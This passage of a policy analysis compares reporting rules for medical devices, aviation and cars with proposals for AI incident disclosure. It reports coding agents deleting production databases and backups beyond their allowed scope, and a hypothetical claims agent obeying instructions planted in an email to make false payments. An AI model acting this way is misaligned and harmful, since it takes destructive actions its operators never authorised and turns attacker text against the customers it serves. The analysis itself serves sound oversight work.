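| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft's service | Its own mailboxes and documents | Notice, the logs behind Copilot's answers, proof that the repair works | A repair after about four months, public notice after about five | In outline; the model's part is unknown |
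| Replit, July 2025 | Replit's platform | The conversation with the agent | An independent record, reliable advice on recovery | Product changes within 72 hours, an offer of a refund | Shared database, yes; the decision to delete, no |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | In a coding tool working with PocketOS's files | The command, the credential, the rules, the conversation | Confirmation that a backup survived | No answer in 30 hours, full recovery within a week | Broad credential, yes; the decision to delete, no |
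| Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon's own systems | Presumably all of them | The internal report | A public statement after press coverage | Disputed |

PocketOS had the clearest record of these customers because the agent ran in its own environment. The company could match the command against Railway's account and did not depend on either supplier for the basic facts. Lemkin had to rely much more on the agent and on Replit, and Copilot's customers had almost nothing that would have shown an attack in progress.

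PocketOS kept the record but could not learn the cause from it. Cursor sent its requests to a model at Anthropic, so PocketOS could no more inspect the inside of the model than a user of a hosted service could. Keeping the record also did not prevent the loss. The credential that made the deletion possible was in PocketOS's own files, and a company that runs an agent among its own files is responsible for finding such credentials before the agent does.

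The insurer is between these customers. It depends on its vendor for the prompts and tool calls, much as Lemkin depended on Replit, but it has its own payment and database records. Lemkin would have been in a stronger position with a database outside Replit's platform. If the insurer also moved its claims agent onto the vendor's payment service, it would give up the part of the record it can now read without asking the vendor.

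Some customers are giving up more than that. In a later post, SaaStr's author writes that he does not know how two of the company's Replit apps are built, but "The agents know." He now uses Claude to direct the Replit agent, and the two challenge each other's work. A second model may catch errors, but its information about the app comes partly from the first one's reports. To evaluate either agent's explanation after an incident, such a company would need a developer who can read the code.

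### Why so few cases become public

These incidents became public in unusual ways. Lemkin and Crane are founders who posted about their own losses, employees leaked Amazon's, and Aim Labs is a research team that publishes flaws. Most deploying companies have no one in those positions, and many have good reasons to keep quiet. If the insurer described the overnight attack on it, other attackers would learn that its agent obeyed an email, and customers would learn that the insurer had given the agent access to far too many files.

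Legal disputes probably keep more cases out of public view. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Companies that settle with a supplier commonly agree to keep the terms confidential, so a supplier may give one customer a full explanation that the next customer with the same problem never sees.

Public databases inherit these gaps and can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, records the loss of all backups, but the AI Incident Database entry mentions that Railway helped recover the data. A company that read only the OECD summary could conclude that data lost in an incident like this can't be recovered.

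Classifying incidents can hide the differences a customer most needs to know. Ezell and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues (2025), who discuss two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after the vehicle misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification system would record both as collisions with similar harm. The Replit and PocketOS cases could both be recorded as "coding agent deletes production database", even though separate databases would have prevented the Replit deletion and the PocketOS agent needed a narrower credential.

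The sample is probably skewed towards sudden, obvious failures. People notice a missing database within minutes, but a claims agent could wrongly refuse one valid claim in fifty for months before anyone noticed, and by then the developer's copies will be gone. The public cases may also make suppliers look more responsive than they usually are, since Masad and Railway were answering customer complaints that many people were reading.

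Four cases cannot show how many companies can trace what their agents did. Asking companies would help only partly, because a company may not know the answer until something goes wrong. Before 24 April, PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent and believed that one of its credentials was for managing web addresses, so it would have had little reason to tell a surveyor that the agent could delete its production data.

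## Rules in other industries and proposals for AI

Lawmakers have already written rules for machines whose makers understand a failure better than the users do. The rules on medical devices, aircraft and cars give some of the facts to the user as well as to the regulator. A hospital receives a warning, an airline usually takes part in the investigation, and a car owner owns the crash data. An insurer would benefit from all three, but none of these rules suits an agent that runs on another company's servers.

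### Medical devices: a warning to every user

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical device manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority, in most cases within 15 days. They must also report any "field safety corrective action", such as a recall or repair that reduces the risk of a serious incident. Article 89 requires them to tell the device's users about that action without delay, in a document called a field safety notice.

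Under the regulation, the manufacturer's notice must identify the affected devices, explain the malfunction and its risks "without understating the level of risk", and list everything users need to do. The manufacturer normally sends a draft to the authority for comment, but can skip this step in an emergency. The final notice goes into a public database. The hospital is therefore told about the problem, what to do and some of the cause, but the final report on the investigation goes only to the authority.

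Article 73 of the EU AI Act closely resembles the part of these rules that concerns authorities, including the 15-day limit and the ban on altering evidence. The Act's nearest equivalent to the field safety notice is Article 20, which requires providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about corrective action. Article 20 has no comparable list of what the notice must contain, so a vendor could comply with a vague message about "security improvements".

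Suppose the insurer's vendor discovers on Monday morning that its filter ignores attachments, and starts fixing it. Under a rule like the one for medical devices, the vendor would tell every customer which version has the flaw, that planted instructions can reach the model through attachments, and that staff should approve payments until the flaw is fixed. The insurer could act on this warning before the attack that night.

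A manufacturer sends the notice only if it decides to correct something, so a vendor that wrongly concludes its product is safe would send nothing. Device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. A similar rule for agents could catch an email that costs hundreds of companies a small amount each, but manufacturers send those reports to the authority.

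A hospital usually has to act before a faulty pump is safe, so the manufacturer has to contact it. A vendor, by contrast, can repair a hosted agent overnight without any customer noticing. An AI rule would therefore have to require notice even when customers have nothing to install, because a customer such as an insurer still needs to check what its agent did before the repair. The notice would also need to include dates and model versions, since a hosted agent can change several times in a month.

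### Aviation: the operator keeps the recorder and joins the investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines. NTSB (2021) rules make the aircraft's operator, usually the airline, responsible for preserving the flight and voice recorders and the maintenance records until the board takes or releases them. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident. NTSB investigators can issue subpoenas and take possession of evidence, and the board decides how to test it. The investigators look for the probable cause and do not assign blame or liability.

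The NTSB can make a company a "party" to the investigation if the company's staff, activities or products were involved and the company can send qualified technical people. According to NTSB guidance (2024), the operator and the manufacturers of the equipment and engines are generally among the parties. Parties help gather the facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB alone analyses the facts and determines the cause. If a party reviews its own procedures after the accident, it has to give the NTSB the results.

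No company has a right to be a party to an NTSB investigation, and the board's choice of parties is final. The board excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Representatives must sign a form certifying that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation, although companies may later use the facts in court within legal limits.

British rules are more specific about flight recorders. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAT.GEN.MPA.195 Handling of flight recorder recordings* requires an operator to preserve the original data for 60 days after an accident unless investigators direct otherwise. The operator must also check regularly that recordings are usable and keep the documentation needed to convert raw data into engineering units. The insurer similarly needs its vendor to preserve the agent's original records, check regularly that they are usable, and keep the documentation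 needed to interpret them.

An aviation-style investigation of the insurer's incident would bring engineers from the insurer, the vendor and the developer together to compare their records. That would help most if each company's part had worked correctly and the harm came from how the parts interacted. Aviation's ban on insurers' representatives would need adapting, because here the insurer operated the AI agent. The insurer could be allowed to send technical staff but not lawyers or claims negotiators.

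The main difficulty in copying the aviation rule is that an airline has the recorder on its own aircraft, while the records of an AI agent's actions are split among the operator, the vendor and the developer. If an AI rule required only the operator to preserve evidence, the insurer would have to keep its emails and payment log, but the vendor and the developer could delete their records. The duty would have to cover all three companies.

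An independent board would also be too slow to decide whether the insurer can restart its agent, since major air accident investigations often take a year or more. It could not examine every $300,000 loss, and would probably choose cases that affect many companies. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI is the closest AI equivalent so far, but OpenAI invited them and they had no power to demand records.

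### Cars: the owner or lessee owns the crash data

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores information from just before and during a crash. *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), a report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, cites an estimate that manufacturers install one in about 96% of new vehicles. At the time, no federal standard settled who owned the data. The Act, which became law on 4 December 2015 according to JD Supra, gives ownership to the vehicle's owner, or to the lessee if the vehicle is leased.

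Anyone else can retrieve the data only with permission from a court or authority, with the owner's or lessee's consent, or for a federal safety investigation, emergency medical care, or traffic research that does not identify the person. Separate federal rules require manufacturers that install these recorders to make sure a tool for reading them is commercially available. Without one, an owner would have a right to data that only the manufacturer could read.

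The rule for leased cars is the closest to the insurer's situation. The insurer rents its agent as a lessee rents a car, and Congress gave the car's data to the lessee, not the leasing company. A similar law for agents would give the insurer the log of its agent's work in a form it could read, including the requests sent to the model, the responses and the tool calls.

Two details of the car law would need changing:

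- The owner or lessee can consent through a subscription agreement that describes how a company will retrieve and use the data. A software vendor could easily put such a clause in its standard terms.
- The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who may not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An AI law would have to settle who can obtain old logs if the insurer changes vendors or sells its claims business.

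A car's data recorder is in the car, but the vendor and the developer hold the equivalent data for a hosted agent. So ownership of that data would help the insurer only if the vendor and the developer also had to keep it and hand it over.

Even in cars, the owner's right to crash recorder data covers only part of what an AI system does. The Senate committee expected the crash recorder to remain separate from the devices and functions that operate an autonomous vehicle. The owner of a self-driving car could therefore own the record of its speed and braking but not any record of why the software braked.

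Congress also asked the road safety regulator to study how long before and after a crash a recorder must capture data for investigators to find the cause. Nobody has set an equivalent period for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues say it is unclear how long before and after an incident a company must log activity. The planted email may have entered an agent's memory weeks before the first false payment.

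### Designing a reporting system for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, to identify the choices involved in designing an incident reporting system for AI. It focuses on harm to people and their rights and leaves out attacks on AI systems. Its advice therefore fits the case in which an agent wrongly refuses 600 claims better than the case in which an attacker takes over the agent.

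The designers of an incident reporting system first have to decide whether it is meant to prevent future harm or hold companies accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people report less freely to an agency that can fine them. They suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets citizens prompt an audit.

They recommend collecting reports from several groups because information about AI incidents is probably spread along the supply chain. In a study they cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports on aircraft hitting wildlife and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. An insurer could similarly fill gaps in a developer's report.

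The first report will often go to the vendor. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported product problems, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Wei and Heim advise both model developers and the companies that serve users to set up channels for such reports. If the vendor does not pass them on, the developer may never learn that the same email is working against many customers.

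The number of reports depends partly on who receives them. The US aviation regulator had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and regularly sends safety feedback to the industry. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

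Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the harm from general-purpose AI is spread over many industries. A close relationship with the agency might also give developers too much influence over it.

After a report arrives, the agency has to decide who else should see it. Wei and Heim favour a layered approach, in which local or industry systems handle limited incidents and pass on lessons that apply more widely. They warn against copying American cybersecurity reporting, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements, some of which overlap. They mainly discuss sharing between agencies and reporting systems. This could produce useful warnings for the insurer, but they do not propose giving a customer the report about its own agent.

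The wording of the rule that triggers a report also matters. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and Kesari (2023) found that companies then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A duty to report when an agent is "compromised" could leave a similar gap if a vendor argued that its agent had only followed instructions.

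Work from 2026 deals more directly with attacks like the one on the insurer. Pustozerova and colleagues separate what a company should log from what it should disclose. They suggest varying a report's detail depending on whether it is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. They do not list the deploying company as a separate audience, but before restarting its agent, the insurer would need something close to the version for reproducing an incident.

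The government warnings that Arnold and Llerena propose would also go directly to companies, as would notices under the legal duty to notify that OpenAI's Chris Lehane supports. The records that Ezell and colleagues want kept would go to investigators instead.

### Four options for deploying companies

Under a duty to notify customers, a developer or vendor that reports an incident to an authority, or repairs a fault that could have harmed customers, would also have to tell the customers. Each notice would describe the affected product and the precautions to take, as a field safety notice does. The insurer would get a notice, but usually not a detailed record of its own case.

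One proposal would give the deploying company ownership of its agent's log, as a driver owns crash data. The vendor would have to supply the log on request or send a copy continuously. The insurer would also need a way to reach the developer if the vendor refused or went bankrupt.

An independent public investigator would collect evidence from every company in the chain and share its findings with them. This would give the insurer the best chance of learning the cause, but only if the investigator accepts the case.

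**Anonymised lessons from regulators.** An agency would remove names from the reports it receives and publish what others can learn from them. The insurer might read that agents are vulnerable to instructions in attachments and change its settings before anyone attacks it, but it would learn nothing about its own incident.

The table shows how well each option withstands the main objections.

| Objection | Notice to customers | Right to the log | Independent investigator | Anonymised lessons |
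|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Holds up | Holds up without the raw reasoning trace | Holds up | Holds up |
| Other customers' privacy | Holds up | Holds up if the vendor separates customers' data | Holds up | Weak while few developers report |
| Help to attackers | Holds up if precautions come before technical details | Mostly holds up | Holds up if publication waits for the repair | Holds up after the repair |
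| Premature conclusions | Holds up if limited to known facts and precautions | Holds up, but entries need explaining | Holds up, but slowly | Holds up |
| Fear of lawsuits | Holds up if notice is not an admission | Needs a duty to keep records | Needs power to demand evidence | Holds up best |

#### Trade secrets in reasoning traces

Competitors could use a large collection of raw reasoning traces to train their own models. A rival might become a customer and provoke incidents to get the traces. The vendor has a similar reason to protect its system prompt, which may be much of what distinguishes its product.

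The insurer usually doesn't need the raw trace, because the inputs, responses and tool calls show what the agent did, and the trace is uncertain evidence of why. If the trace is important, an investigator could read it. The NTSB lets companies mark material as a trade secret, but it can still publish the material when needed to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause. It must first give the company at least 10 days' notice. An investigator of AI incidents with the same power could publish the sentence in which a model decided to follow the attacker's instructions and keep the rest of the trace confidential.

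#### Other customers' privacy

A log of the insurer's agent should contain the insurer's own emails, payments and policy files. If another customer's data appears in it, the vendor has mixed the two customers' information, and both customers need to know. The vendor can remove the other customer's details before handing over the log.

British rules generally let an operator use cockpit audio only for safety and only with the crew's consent. The insurer's staff who write to the claims agent could reasonably ask for similar limits on using the log to judge their performance.

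Anonymised lessons are the hardest to keep private because so few frontier developers file reports. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could learn about a competitor's incident by submitting carefully designed reports and comparing them with the published totals. They suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. But the insurer could not tell from a category such as "prompt injection, financial loss" which setting to change.

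#### Help to attackers

An AI rule should not require vendors to publish warnings immediately in a public database, because criminals could exploit a notice that a filter ignores attachments. This is less of a concern when a device manufacturer warns hospitals about a worn part. An AI vendor could warn its customers first and withhold the technical cause until after the repair. Some customers would leak the warning, but an instruction to require approval for payments would give attackers little help.

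Sharing the log of one incident adds less risk, because the attacker already knows what the email said. Detailed filter scores are an exception, since a criminal posing as a customer could use them to improve the next attack. The vendor could instead say only whether the filter ran and whether it blocked the email.

Delaying disclosure until a repair is ready works poorly when the weakness is in the model. Wei and Heim note that developers can patch security flaws but cannot as easily remove behaviour that occurs only some of the time. If a rule lets a developer keep the cause secret until the repair is complete, customers may never learn it. The rule should set a final date for disclosure, which an authority could extend for a stated reason.

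#### Premature conclusions

Early explanations are often wrong. OpenAI's first account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face differed from the conclusion METR and Redwood reached a month later. A vendor that immediately blames the model may have to withdraw the statement, and customers who rely on it may switch off a safe product or keep using a dangerous one.

The vendor can avoid this by first reporting what it has observed, which versions are involved and what customers should do, and adding the cause later. Wei and Heim recommend the same phased approach for reports to governments about severe incidents. The objection also doesn't rule out a right to a log, because the log need not contain anyone's conclusions. The insurer could still misread the log, so the vendor should have to explain what each type of entry means, much as an airline keeps the information needed to decode its flight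 recorder data.

An independent investigator can wait for better evidence, but the insurer would have to decide what to do about its agent in the meantime. The NTSB can publish facts and safety recommendations before it determines a cause, and a body investigating AI incidents would need to do the same.

#### Fear of lawsuits

This objection is the best supported. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Wei and Heim also cite research showing that companies worried about litigation may deliberately document less. A right to the log could therefore leave the insurer with less evidence, unless the law also specified which records the vendor must keep and for how long.

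Lawmakers can provide that a notice is not an admission of fault, as NIS2 does in part. Barring the log itself from use in court would go too far, because the insurer might then learn that the vendor's filter failed and still be unable to recover its loss. The log could also hurt the insurer's own case. Drivers run the same risk under the car law, since crash data can show that a driver was speeding as well as that the airbag failed.

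This fear interferes least with sharing anonymised lessons if the agency that collects the reports cannot punish anyone. An investigator can reduce the fear by excluding lawyers and declining to assign blame, but a developer facing a large claim may still refuse to cooperate, so the investigator would need the power to demand records. The federal proposal to limit agencies' action against companies that report cyber incidents would not remove the fear of a customer's lawsuit. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation, where companies must report certain events and the rules protect people who report honest mistakes. Under that model, a vendor's engineer could report, without being punished, that the filter had ignored attachments for three months, and the vendor would still have to give the insurer its log.
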